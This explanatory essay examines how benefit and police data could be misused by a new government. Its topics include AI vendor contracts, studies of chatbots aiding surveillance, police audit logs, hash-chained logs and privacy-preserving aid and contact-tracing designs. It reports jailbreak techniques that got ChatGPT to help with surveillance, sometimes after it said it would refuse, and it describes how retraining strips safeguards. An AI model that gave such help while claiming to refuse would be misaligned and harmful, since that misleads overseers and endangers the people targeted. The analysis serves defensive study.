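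Anthropic had insisted on stricter contract language but could not see what the department did with Claude. OpenAI accepted looser terms but kept the model and the filters under its own control. If OpenAI's description of this arrangement is accurate, it is more likely to notice a breach. But it may have less basis for calling something a breach, because a new government can change what is lawful. For example, a vendor bound to allow all lawful purposes would have had trouble objecting to ICE's use of Medicaid addresses once a judge had accepted that a 1952 statute required the health department to share them.

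Anthropic's wording would not have helped much either, because it protected "Americans". On an ordinary reading, that does not cover the non-citizens whom the official in the invented case wants to find. The Privacy Act has the same gap.

### How often models refuse

A contract matters less if the model reliably refuses surveillance requests, so researchers have measured how often models refuse. Hussain sent 110 requests to ChatGPT through its public website between March and May 2026. They covered seven kinds of surveillance task, including locating individuals, planning camera networks and writing face-recognition code. Half were plain instructions, and the rest used techniques that earlier research had found to get around refusals.

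A manual review of every answer found substantive help in 33 of the 55 replies to plain requests and 40 of the 55 replies to the other requests. In some cases ChatGPT said it would not help but then gave detailed instructions or working code, so counting stated refusals would overstate the protection.

Hussain's study shows that a person without special skill could often get help with surveillance from ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. But the 60 per cent for plain requests is not a general rate for ChatGPT, because Hussain chose the requests to show a range of outputs, not to be a representative sample. Some of the requests could also have been ordinary engineering jobs, such as a face-recognition system for several cameras. The two halves of the study described different scenarios, so the gap between their results does not measure how well the techniques work.

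In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations from seven families to help people resist authority by getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Another model classified the replies. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the 14,650 requests in the sample. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience, but they usually still declined to help.

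The two studies used different models and different requests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that after the election, the invented agency's assistant may well refuse to tell a caseworker how to avoid carrying out an unjust order, yet give the addresses to the official who issued it.

Neither study gave a model access to a government's files. Hussain mentions an earlier set of tests, the Dictatorship Eval, that hides some authoritarian requests inside code. This is a little closer to how an agency would use a model, since much of the agency's work would reach the model from other software rather than from a person typing a question.

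### Requests that give nothing away

Suppose the agency's software sends its assistant the request "Give the current mailing address for case 48213." A clerk might need the address to send a letter about a missed renewal, or immigration officers might need it to arrest the tenant. The model receives the same words in both cases and returns the same address, because nothing in the request would trigger a refusal trained to recognise immigration enforcement.

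Officers who already have a list of names from another agency can match it to case numbers elsewhere, then ask the assistant only for addresses, without mentioning immigration status. The model could require a reason for each lookup, but officials can give a false one as easily as they can with a database.

Even if small clues in the timing or wording helped identify some arrest lookups, a filter could still block mostly ordinary ones if arrest lookups are rare. Suppose the agency makes 10,000 address lookups a day, 10 of them for arrests. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop nine arrest lookups and about 100 ordinary ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. Caseworkers would complain about unsent letters, and the vendor would have a legitimate reason to loosen the filter, as Anthropic did for the CDC.

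A model has a better chance of catching the request in the original example, where the official asks for every household that includes a person without lawful status, because the combination of fields and the size of the list both look unusual. But ordinary software can also count rows and block combinations of fields, more predictably than a language model can, and the agency's engineers can switch off either safeguard.

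### Making refusals harder to remove

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried to make this harder. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes training models against simulated attempts to remove their safeguards, and reports that the safeguards then survived hundreds of steps of retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested this approach again and found that small changes in how the attack was run could make the protection look far weaker.

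O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about biological threats from the data before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats. This was more than ten times better than earlier methods, but the models could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request.

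Because of that limitation, leaving knowledge out of a model would not keep a benefits system from being used for surveillance. The method works when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with a recipe for a pathogen. To find a household, a model needs only the address in the agency's own database and the skill that caseworkers use every day to send letters. Without that skill, the model would no longer be a useful assistant. Tamper-resistant training could at most protect the model's refusals of certain requests, and a government that found them too hard to undo could run a different open model.

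### Agents that follow the law

Anthropic wanted Claude to observe limits stricter than the law. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should at least obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that developers should design advanced agents to refuse illegal actions, even when they would serve the person or body the agent works for. The argument draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has an independent duty to obey the law and is accountable for breaking it, so an employer cannot escape the law by giving an illegal job to an employee. That protection disappears if software without that duty does the employee's job.

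If the IRS had used a law-following AI agent instead of its matching script in 2025, the agent should have rejected ICE's whole request, because the request named a single officer as personally engaged in every case. To get around the agent, officials would have had to do the matching some other way.

But the agent would have needed its own interpretation of "personally and directly engaged", because the government's lawyers argued for a much looser reading. If its designers had told it to defer to the agency's lawyers, it would have sent the addresses. Relying on its own interpretation would have meant a private vendor's product overruling the government on a disputed point of law. Waiting for the courts is safer, but they may allow a use as well as block it. An agent that ran voter checks through SAVE would have had to stop when a trial judge set the system aside in June 2026, and could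 have started again after the Supreme Court suspended her judgment in September.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further difficulties. The first is that legislators wrote existing laws for humans, and an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Looking up an address is an ordinary clerical task, but an agent that does it for 2 million addresses in an hour produces a national register of where people live. The second is that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to assign to software. For the address request, the relevant intent is that of an official whom the agent cannot question.

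If a successor changes the law, as happened with the census rules in 1942, the agent will comply without any change to its code. The protection therefore lasts only as long as it takes to change the law. Roosevelt's officials needed more than two years, but an American agency today can add a routine use in about a month, and if an old override clause already applies, there is no delay.

The successor can also change vendors. If law-following is just a feature that one company offers, an agency can buy a model without it. A statute could require agencies to use only law-following models, but the successor would control the agencies that have to obey it. Someone outside the successor's control would have to test the models and be able to stop a purchase.

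### Officials who might have refused

Automation may weaken existing safeguards as well as fail to add new ones. Amodei made this argument about autonomous weapons, saying that constitutional protections in the military "depend on humans who would disobey illegal orders", according to the privacy website I Am Not the Product. Benefit agencies also depend on such people. A census director resisted the FBI in 1940, and IRS officials refused ICE's first requests in 2025.

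Whether anyone refuses an order depends on how many people are needed to carry it out, as well as on their courage. If an operation needs *n* employees, and each would refuse independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that only 2 per cent of employees would refuse an order to look up families for removal. The chance that somebody refuses is about 98 per cent if the job takes 200 clerks, but only 2 per cent if one engineer can do it with an AI assistant.

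Real employees don't decide independently, since they watch each other and share managers. If one refuses, the other 199 may carry on with the work. Leaders can also replace people who refuse, as they did at the Census Bureau and Social Security. Some officials have done more than anyone asked, like the Dutch registrar who adapted his population files for the occupiers.

A trained refusal has some advantages over these people. Threats to a career don't affect it, and it applies equally in every office that uses the model. But because it is uniform, a new version or a new contract can remove it everywhere at once, whereas leaders who want 200 compliant clerks have to find 200 people willing to comply.

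A person who refuses a request can also tell others about it, as Tiffany Flick did in her sworn account of DOGE's access to Social Security's files. When an AI assistant inside the agency refuses a request, the official who made it sees an error message, and nobody outside learns of it unless the system sends them a record.

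## Audit logs: what licence-plate search records revealed

An audit log can give outsiders that record, but few people outside a benefits agency see its logs. The best evidence of what outsiders can do with such logs comes from a police system. Flock Safety runs roadside cameras that read the plates of passing cars, and officers enter a reason when they search the plate records. Starting in 2025, journalists, researchers and state officials obtained logs of millions of searches. They found that local officers had run searches for immigration enforcement, in some places against state law.

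### What a search leaves behind

Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system. An officer can search their own department's cameras and those of any department that shares with it, often thousands of networks at once.

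*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) describes two monthly reports available to each department. One lists searches by the department's own officers, and the other lists outside agencies' searches of its cameras. In 2025, entries gave the officer's identity and agency, the time, the plate, the number of networks searched and the reason for the search, but not what it found.

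A nationwide search therefore left an entry in the logs of thousands of departments. If one department refused to release its log, another might release one containing the same search. The licence-plate searches came to light in months, while the Census Bureau's 1943 list of names, also exposed by copies in other offices, took more than 60 years.

### What the logs showed

The first big release was the search log of the Danville, Illinois, police, which anonymous researchers obtained through a public-records request and gave to reporters. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, so it asked officers who had access. Some searches mentioning ICE dated from the Biden administration, but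 every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration, and this new use required no change to the cameras or software.

In 2023, Illinois banned the use of its licence-plate data for immigration or abortion enforcement. The law requires out-of-state police to declare in writing that they will not use the data for these purposes. Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, had set up its system to let others search without the declaration. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias counted 262 immigration-related searches there between mid-January and the end of April 2025 (Adams, 2025, *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*). A Texas sheriff's office had also searched more than 83,000 cameras in several states, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Giannoulias told Flock to cut off out-of-state agencies' access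 to Mount Prospect's system.

His office then sampled 12 Illinois police agencies. According to its statement in the Wednesday Journal (2025), it found in August that US Customs and Border Protection had been searching Illinois cameras under a Flock pilot programme that the company's leadership had not known about. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that the company had gone back to the audit logs to find out what had happened. Flock paused its federal pilots but denied breaking the law. The Illinois statute contains no specific penalty, as Adams (2025) notes in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*.

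The Washington researchers requested records from 48 agencies in their state, where the law restricts police help with civil immigration enforcement. At least eight had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten departments that had not explicitly authorised it. The researchers could not tell whether those departments had ticked a box for nationwide sharing without understanding it. The logs and the settings often did not match. In Renton, the settings listed 91 organisations whose cameras the police could search, but the log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

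Police also found violations when they checked their own logs. In June 2026 a San Francisco police audit found about 300 searches on behalf of out-of-state and federal agencies, in violation of state law, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The chief said immigration agencies had not accessed the data directly (Mission Local, 2026). Recommendations published by the City of Berkeley (2026) describe another Californian city where a statewide search feature had been on for more than a year without the police knowing, allowing about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief switched off all 30 cameras, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

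All these counts are minimums, because they depend on officers typing an honest reason. In Atlanta, outside agencies searched the police cameras 10.6 million times in 2025, and 3,383 of those searches, about one in 3,100, used immigration keywords, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025). But Dave Maass of EFF told the Wisconsin Examiner about a nationwide log of 11.4 million searches in which about 14.5 per cent gave only the word "investigation" as the reason and another 22,743 gave only dots. If 1 per cent of the "investigation" searches concerned immigration, that would be about 16,500 searches, four times as many as reporters found in the Danville log.

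### How police and the company responded

A police intelligence centre near Houston, whose members include the FBI and ICE, advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searches because the public could request the logs, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*.

Flock tried to use the reason field to control access. In June 2025 it introduced a filter to block searches whose stated purpose was illegal in the state that owned the cameras. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, reports that officers found they could type "investigation" or "hehehe" instead. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, which gave officers a list of acceptable answers. Some officers still openly chose immigration enforcement as their reason. In January 2026 officers of Florida's wildlife commission searched more than 5,000 networks under labels such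 as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", according to 404 Media.

Flock made larger changes in August 2026, after the Washington Post found at least 50 officers who had been accused or convicted of using plate readers to spy on people, often former partners. The company said it would require a criminal case number for every search, which an auditor can compare with the case file, and automatically review all searches for abnormal activity. It also cut the default storage period for plate scans from 30 days to seven. Missouri's governor ordered police to audit their searches every month, as Lartey (2026) reports in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*. More than 80 communities have rejected or dropped Flock, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*.

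### How to make a log tamper-evident

Outsiders can rely on a log only if they can tell when someone has changed it. Van Pelt, a critic of Flock who runs the website HaveIBeenFlocked, found that entries in two police departments' public logs changed between downloads. In one case, two searches from 4 March 2026 disappeared overnight and two others appeared in their place, with new identification numbers and different times. *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* reports that between 3 and 8 per cent of the entries that should have stayed the same differed from one download to the next. This might be tampering, but van Pelt also suggests that the page may draw on several copies of a database that are not always all available. The finding covers only the public logs, not the fuller ones that police receive.

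The fingerprints that chain a tamper-evident log together are hashes, like the scrambled strings that states send to the food-aid clearinghouse. Changing one character of a text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same one. If H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry i is:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

If an administrator changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000 from "locate for removal" to "eligibility review", h(500) changes, which changes h(501), and so on up to h(1000). Anyone who wrote down the old h(1000) can then see that someone altered the log.

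An administrator who alters the log can recompute the hashes of a million entries in a few seconds on an ordinary computer, and the change can go unnoticed if nobody outside the agency has the old value. A typical hash is only 32 bytes, so an outside witness, such as a court or a foreign university, could store the latest one every hour. The administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent. Several witnesses should also compare their copies, in case the agency shows each of them a different chain.

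An auditor would need all the entries after entry 500 to check it against h(1000). A hash tree avoids this. The system hashes every entry, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, an auditor can check entry 3 against the root using the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the check, so checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A family could use this to confirm that the log contains a particular lookup of its file without seeing anyone else's entries.

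### What a new administrator can still do

Hashes protect entries that the system has already written. They cannot make it write new ones, so an administrator can switch off the log.

A whistleblower alleges that something similar happened at the National Labor Relations Board, an independent federal agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (MPR News, 2025) describes the disclosure to Congress by Daniel Berulis, who worked in the agency's IT department. Berulis says DOGE engineers arrived in early March 2025 and demanded accounts with almost unrestricted power to read, copy and change data. When an employee suggested setting up the accounts so that the agency could track their use, IT staff were told to stay out of DOGE's way. Berulis says he later saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave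 the network. According to him, the logs that should have recorded outgoing traffic were missing, and some actions could be traced only to a "deleted account".

The agency denied giving DOGE access and said its own investigation had found no breach. A former FBI cybersecurity specialist who reviewed Berulis's evidence found it alarming but said only an investigation could prove who was responsible. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined DOGE's access between 16 April and 25 July 2025, when team members were formally on loan to the agency. They did not log in during that time, according to a summary by Legis1. GAO left out the weeks in March to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's inspector general, which was still open when GAO published its report in April 2026.

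A hash chain with an outside witness would have shown that existing entries had been deleted, but it would not have revealed actions taken while logging was off. Engineers can partly fix this by having the system send the witness a new hash every minute, even when nobody is using the system. If the hashes stop, the witness knows that something is wrong, but not what happened during the gap.

An administrator can also leave the log running, export the data and search the copy elsewhere. The log would show one large export but none of the later searches. The Social Security data that DOGE staff shared through Cloudflare and the Medicaid file that ICE sent to Palantir over Teams had both left the systems that might have logged their use. A user can also tell someone the result of a single search, and the log could record the search but not the conversation. Lartey describes an officer in San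 Jose, California, who looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and then told the cousin where she had been.

Police can have Flock automatically compare every passing car with a list of plates that only ICE maintains, and alert them to matches. The police in Sparks, Nevada, used this list even though their public page named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). A review of search reasons would probably miss these alerts because no officer types a query. A benefits agency could similarly schedule a nightly report of changed addresses, so its log has to cover automatic jobs as well as people's requests.

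Finally, the people in charge can ignore the log. Sedro-Woolley told the Washington researchers that it had no audit records to release because it had never run the reports. Five other cities argued that logs they had not reviewed were not public records. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock system, and The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Georgia chief who allegedly searched for his former girlfriend's car hundreds of times. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, argues that reviews also fail when the auditors are understaffed.

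The Illinois logs led to action because Giannoulias could demand that Flock change its system and did not answer to the police who had run the searches. A benefits agency's log would have less effect if its only reader were an inspector the new leadership could dismiss. Even a perfect log would reveal little if the leadership had publicly ordered caseworkers to find people for removal, because it would show only that they had obeyed.

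### Letting people see who looked

Estonia lets more people check the log by showing it to those whose records officials open. A "data tracker" on the state portal shows residents which institutions have viewed their data in participating registers, including the population register. A separate health portal shows patients who has opened their medical records. Estonia's data-protection inspectorate has fined police officers and health workers for looking people up out of curiosity. Those fines show that the country enforces its rules against individual snooping, but they do not show what happens when a government itself orders the searches.

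In the invented agency, such a page would make a mass search hard to keep secret, because the same entry would appear for thousands of households on the same day. Only one person would need to notice and call a journalist. But by then the agency would already have the addresses, and a family afraid of the government may not want to log in to a government website to check. The new leadership could also hide the entries under an exemption for investigations, or close the page. People would notice if it closed, which is an advantage over an internal log.

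### Logging an AI assistant

When an official uses an AI assistant, one prompt can set off hundreds of searches. If the agency logged only prompts, an auditor might see "review eligibility in district 12" but not that the assistant opened 40,000 files. The agency would also need to log every tool call, the records it returned and the answer the official received. Flock's logs left out results, so a reader could see that an officer had searched for a car but not whether they had found it.

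The database and the tools should write these entries, not the language model, because a model's account of its own actions may be incomplete or wrong. Each entry also needs the official's identity, which the assistant has to pass along with each call, as it would for access control. Otherwise the log may list the assistant as the user for every lookup.

Nobody can read that many entries, and police departments already have this problem. A department that promises to review nationwide searches of its cameras has to check about 150,000 a week, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. At one minute each, this would take more than 60 full-time employees.

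Software can check every logged search. Flock's review tool, Audit Assistance, looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. A Georgia sheriff credited it with exposing three deputies who had allegedly tracked people they knew (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). The ACLU points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. Flock keeps the tool's criteria secret so that officers cannot evade them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to test the tool.

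A tool of this kind may work well against a stalker, whose searches differ from those of other officers, but it is less suited to detecting misuse ordered by new leadership. If the agency orders 500 caseworkers to look up families for removal, those lookups soon become normal. To detect them, the software would have to compare current use with a fixed record of use from before the change. It would also have to send its warnings to someone outside the agency, or the new leadership could raise the threshold until the warnings stopped.

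A detailed log is also dangerous in itself. Several police departments released Flock logs without blacking out the plates. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that HaveIBeenFlocked turned the logs into a searchable database of more than 2.3 million plates, exposing active investigations and the people police had searched for. Flock responded by severely limiting the information in its logs, which protected drivers' privacy but made it harder for journalists and regulators to find misuse.

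In a benefit system, the log could preserve information that the agency deliberately deleted. Suppose the invented agency no longer stores immigration status, but a caseworker once typed, "The mother in case 48213 has no papers. Can her son still get health cover?" The prompt log contains her status, linked to a case number and so to an address. New leadership could have the assistant search old prompts for similar sentences. Homeland Security already keeps details of people other offices check through SAVE.

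The agency could reduce this risk by deleting the text of prompts after a few months and keeping only their hashes, which would leave the chain intact. It would have to add a random value to each prompt before hashing it and delete that value too, or someone could guess short prompts and check them against the hashes. For the entries it keeps, it could replace case numbers with codes that only an outside auditor can reverse. The auditor could then investigate a suspicious search, but a successor who wanted to identify the families in the entries would have a reason to try to get the auditor's key.

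## Aid distribution and contact tracing: systems built to hold less

An agency that keeps detailed files or logs has to protect them from all its future leaders. Engineers can instead build a system so that whoever takes it over finds little to use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has helped design such systems for handing out aid in war zones, where an armed group may capture an office with its computers still running. During the COVID-19 pandemic, engineers took the same approach to apps that warned people who had been near someone infected. The methods could also protect the files an AI assistant reads, although these systems did not use AI models.

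### Purpose limitation by design

Ordinary purpose limitation forbids using data for anything other than its original purpose. Marelli (2024), in *Designing for data protection*, describes a technical version, in which such use fails because whoever attempts it lacks the necessary data or keys. To check a design, an engineer lists what each party holds and works out what else that party could do with it. The engineer disregards promises about conduct, because a successor may not keep them. Marelli works for the ICRC and helped to design one of the systems below, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

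He advises designers to narrow the purpose first. An app that only has to notify people who were near an infected person can work with random numbers. If its purpose is to "perform contact tracing", officials may also expect it to enforce quarantine or find the source of an outbreak, which takes names and locations. Germany's Luca app was built to give health authorities the names and phone numbers of people who had visited a venue, and the police also obtained visitors' details from it. A leaked database from a comparable Australian system revealed the locations of defence sites and domestic violence shelters.

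Marelli also argues that counting the data a system collects is a poor test. Two contact-tracing systems may record the same meetings, one on a government server and the other on millions of phones, but the government can search only the records on its server.

The invented agency's AI assistant would likewise need a narrow purpose, such as "list the documents missing from the open case". This could be expensive because, as Marelli accepts, an organisation may have to build a separate system for each purpose.

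### An aid card without a name

Aid workers traditionally check recipients against a paper list, and anyone who gets hold of the list can see who is on it. Many digital replacements put the same details in a central database, sometimes with fingerprints. In *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023) describe an alternative that keeps the information on recipients' own smart cards or phones. They worked on it with the ICRC's data protection office for more than a year.

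The card holds the household's entitlement, such as five bags of rice a month, and a secret number that all the household's cards share. It also has a number for cancelling the card, a record of the last round in which it was used, and a key for signing claims. It does not need a name or an address. A claim works like this:

1. ICRC staff check that the household is eligible, usually with the help of local people, and issue its cards.
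2. A family member takes one of the cards to a distribution station, which another organisation may run. The station sends the card the number of the current round and a list of cancelled cards.
3. If the card is not on the list and the round is not an old one, it computes a tag from the household's secret and the round number.
4. The station receives the entitlement, the tag and a signed proof that the claim is genuine. If the tag is new, staff hand over the goods and store it.

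The tag prevents double claims without identifying anyone. It is F(*k*, *r*), where *k* is the household's secret, *r* is the round, and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without *k*. Suppose the mother's card produces the tag 7F3A in March. If her son brings the household's second card that month, it produces the same tag and the station refuses the claim. In April both cards produce a new tag, say C210, which the station cannot link to the March one.

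Auditors need to check that the station did not sell the rice. For each claim, the card signs a commitment, which hides the amount received but can be combined with other commitments to check their total. A commitment to an amount *m* has the form *gᵐhˢ*, where *g* and *h* are public and *s* is a random number that hides *m*. Multiplying the commitments of households that received 5, 3 and 4 bags gives a commitment to 12. The station reveals only the total and the sum of the random numbers. The auditor checks that these match the combined commitment and compares the total with the warehouse records. Unlike the licence-plate logs, this record lets an outsider check the operator without exposing the people in it.

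The prototype was fast enough to serve people in a queue. On an ordinary smart card, a claim took about 0.8 seconds, plus 3.3 seconds to process a list of 512 cancelled cards. The processing time grows with the list, so a national agency with 20,000 cancelled cards would need about two minutes per claim. It would have to shorten the list or use phones, which are faster.

The privacy proof also has exceptions. It covers only households with the same entitlement, so staff could recognise the only family that receives nine bags. It also leaves out cases where the station has cancelled one household's cards and not another's. The registration office keeps a file linking each household to its cancellation number, and it learns names and places of residence when it checks eligibility. This suggests that someone who took over both the office and the station could trap a family by cancelling its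 cards and waiting for a person whose card fails.

The design therefore removes the record of who collected aid, when and where, but retains the list of who is enrolled and keeps it from the stations and auditors. Wang and colleagues have to trust the registration office, which the ICRC usually runs under its legal immunities. A government benefits agency is its own registration office, so a successor government would control the part of the system that this design protects least.

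Some programmes give people a budget to spend in shops instead of a fixed package. *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) extends privacy-preserving aid distribution to these programmes. Each household's balance is stored in an encrypted database, and the household's cards read and update it without revealing which entry they used. Bank cards would be simpler, but banks have to check customers against government lists and report any matches.

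### Detecting duplicates without a readable database

The card does not stop someone from registering twice under two names. Many people in war zones have no identity documents, so aid agencies have turned to fingerprints and iris scans, which create the kind of database that the Taliban inherited in Afghanistan. In *Janus*, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) designed a check that reveals to the registration office only whether the applicant is already enrolled.

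The strongest version of Janus splits every scan between two offices. Suppose a fingerprint code is 1011 (real codes are much longer). The registration station draws a random code, say 0110, and keeps it. It sends the other office 1101, which has a 1 wherever the fingerprint code and the random code differ, and deletes the original. Each half on its own is random, and combining them restores the fingerprint code.

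When a new applicant arrives, the two offices run a joint encrypted calculation that combines the halves and compares them with the new scan. Neither office sees the stored fingerprints, and only the registration station gets the answer. If soldiers capture the station, they get only half of each code. To check whether a prisoner is enrolled, they need the other office, which can stop responding. The offices can periodically replace both halves with new random ones, so a half stolen in January cannot be combined with one stolen in June.

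EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions:

| How the version protects scans | People enrolled in the test | Time for one check | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits each scan between two offices | 1,000 | 39 seconds with two irises, 52 with four fingers | 0.93 or 2.36 GiB |
| One office holds encrypted scans, the other holds the key | 8,000 | 40 seconds with two irises, 4.4 with four fingers | 56 or 155 MiB |
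| Keeps scans in a sealed part of a processor | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 KiB |

They used random data instead of real scans, so the tests measured speed, not accuracy. They calculated error rates separately. If each comparison has probability *p* of finding a false match, a newcomer compared with *N* people is wrongly turned away with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at one in 10,000 and 10,000 people enrolled, that is 63 per cent. Requiring four fingers to match, each with a false-match rate of 1 per cent, lowers *p* to one in 100 million and the chance of a wrongful refusal to one in 10,000.

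Janus suits aid programmes of this size better than national ones. With 2 million people enrolled, a check using the same four fingers would wrongly reject about 2 per cent of newcomers. If checking time grows in proportion to enrolment, the encrypted version would take about 18 minutes per check on one processor core.

Janus also depends on the two offices not colluding. Both belong to the ICRC, but the second can be its headquarters in Switzerland or a delegation in a stable country, so a militia that captures a local branch does not control both. Two departments of one government would not provide this protection.

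### Prototypes and their users

None of these aid systems appears to have reached real recipients yet. An ICRC adviser said in 2023 that the organisation still had to do a feasibility study of the card system, according to *Safe Aid*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place. A separate ICRC project developed digital tokens that people could spend with local suppliers without giving their names. The ICRC (2023) reported that the prototype was ready but that it had put the field test on hold for lack of money. According to idw, a German science news service, Lueks could imagine a prototype combining Janus with the aid cards. Biometric Update describes another project on protecting biometric data, which had the ICRC as a partner and was due to run until March 2026.

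Besides money, another obstacle is that the people who run aid programmes want information that these designs withhold. In *A Privacy-Preserving Aid Distribution System with Assessment Capabilities*, a talk on later work with the ICRC, Knabenhans gives two examples. Staff may want to know what percentage of pregnant recipients collected their aid, or they may want contact details for people over 60 who missed the last three rounds. The second request is humane, since those people may be ill, but answering it requires linking names to claims.

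Knabenhans and his colleagues propose encryption that releases only approved statistics. An operator could still run the same statistic on 100 households and then on 99 of them, and the difference would reveal the missing household's answer. To prevent this, the researchers propose making each set of encrypted records usable for only one calculation. A benefits agency would face similar requests from its own managers, and any exception the agency made for them would also be available to a successor.

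### Two kinds of contact tracing

Contact-tracing apps, by contrast, reached the public. The decentralised design known as DP-3T came from a group of mostly European universities and is described in Troncoso, Payer and colleagues' *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020). *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) dates the pilot of the Swiss version, SwissCovid, to 25 May 2020. The app ran on an interface developed by Apple and Google. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) describes the two companies' own protocol as very similar to DP-3T.

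Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, wait at the same bus stop. Anna's phone broadcasts a random number over Bluetooth, which it changes about every 15 minutes. At the bus stop the number is 4417, and Ben's phone stores it. Four days later Anna tests positive, and the health authority authorises her to upload her recent numbers to a server. Ben's phone downloads the server's list, finds 4417 and warns him. The comparison happens on his phone, so the server never receives his identity, the place or any record that they met. Phones and the server delete the data after 14 days.

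Troncoso and colleagues argue that nobody can force the server's operator, by subpoena or other means, to hand over more, because the operator has nothing else. The police could still seize Ben's phone, but they would find a list of random numbers from strangers. To learn that 4417 was Anna's, they would also need information from her phone.

Infected users have less protection. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) argues that DP-3T reveals too much about them to the public, and Marelli accepts part of this criticism. In the deployed version, the numbers that an infected person's phone broadcast on one day can be linked to each other, so someone with enough Bluetooth receivers around a city could reconstruct the person's route. A government would have to install the receivers beforehand and would learn only about people who tested positive and uploaded their numbers.

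Singapore's TraceTogether also stored encounters on phones, but the health ministry's server issued the numbers that phones exchanged and could link them to registered users. People who tested positive uploaded the numbers their phones had received, and the ministry used them to identify contacts. Troncoso and colleagues classify OpenTrace, the published version of TraceTogether's code, as a centralised design. *SpreadMeNot* points out that in PEPP-PT, a similar European proposal, anyone with the server's keys could track every registered user.

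In June 2020 a Singaporean minister said that TraceTogether data was purely for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. No new party had taken power and nobody had changed the software. As with SAVE, an existing general law was enough to open the data to another use. In February parliament passed a law restricting police access to seven categories of serious crime. The law narrowed police access but also confirmed it, and a later parliament could add an eighth category. Under a similar law in Switzerland, the police could not have obtained a list of Ben's contacts from the SwissCovid server.

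### Splitting a key among three holders

A benefits agency cannot leave all its data on recipients' phones, because caseworkers have to read the files. Threshold decryption lets the agency store a field that it can read only with someone else's help. For example, the invented agency could encrypt immigration status and divide the key among itself, a court and an ombudsman, so that any two of them together could decrypt it.

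Let the key be 42. To split it, a trusted computer draws a line that starts at 42 and rises by a random amount, here 15, at each step:

f(*x*) = 42 + 15*x*

The agency gets the value at step 1, which is 57. The court gets 72 and the ombudsman 87. The computer then deletes the key and the line.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work back to its start, which is the key. The agency and the court compute 2 × 57 − 72 = 42. On its own, the agency knows that the line passes through 57 but not how steeply it rises, so the key could be 50 with a step of 7, or 30 with a step of 27. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so that every possible key is equally consistent with a single share.

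This is secret sharing. Once two holders have put the key together, anyone who sees it can decrypt every record from then on. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder apply its share to one record at a time and send only the result. Suppose decrypting a certain record means multiplying the key by 10. The agency computes 57 × 10 = 570, and the court computes 72 × 10 = 720. Combining them as before gives 2 × 570 − 720 = 420, which is 42 × 10, and nobody has assembled the key. In this toy version, anyone could divide 570 by 10 to recover the agency's share. Real systems replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse.

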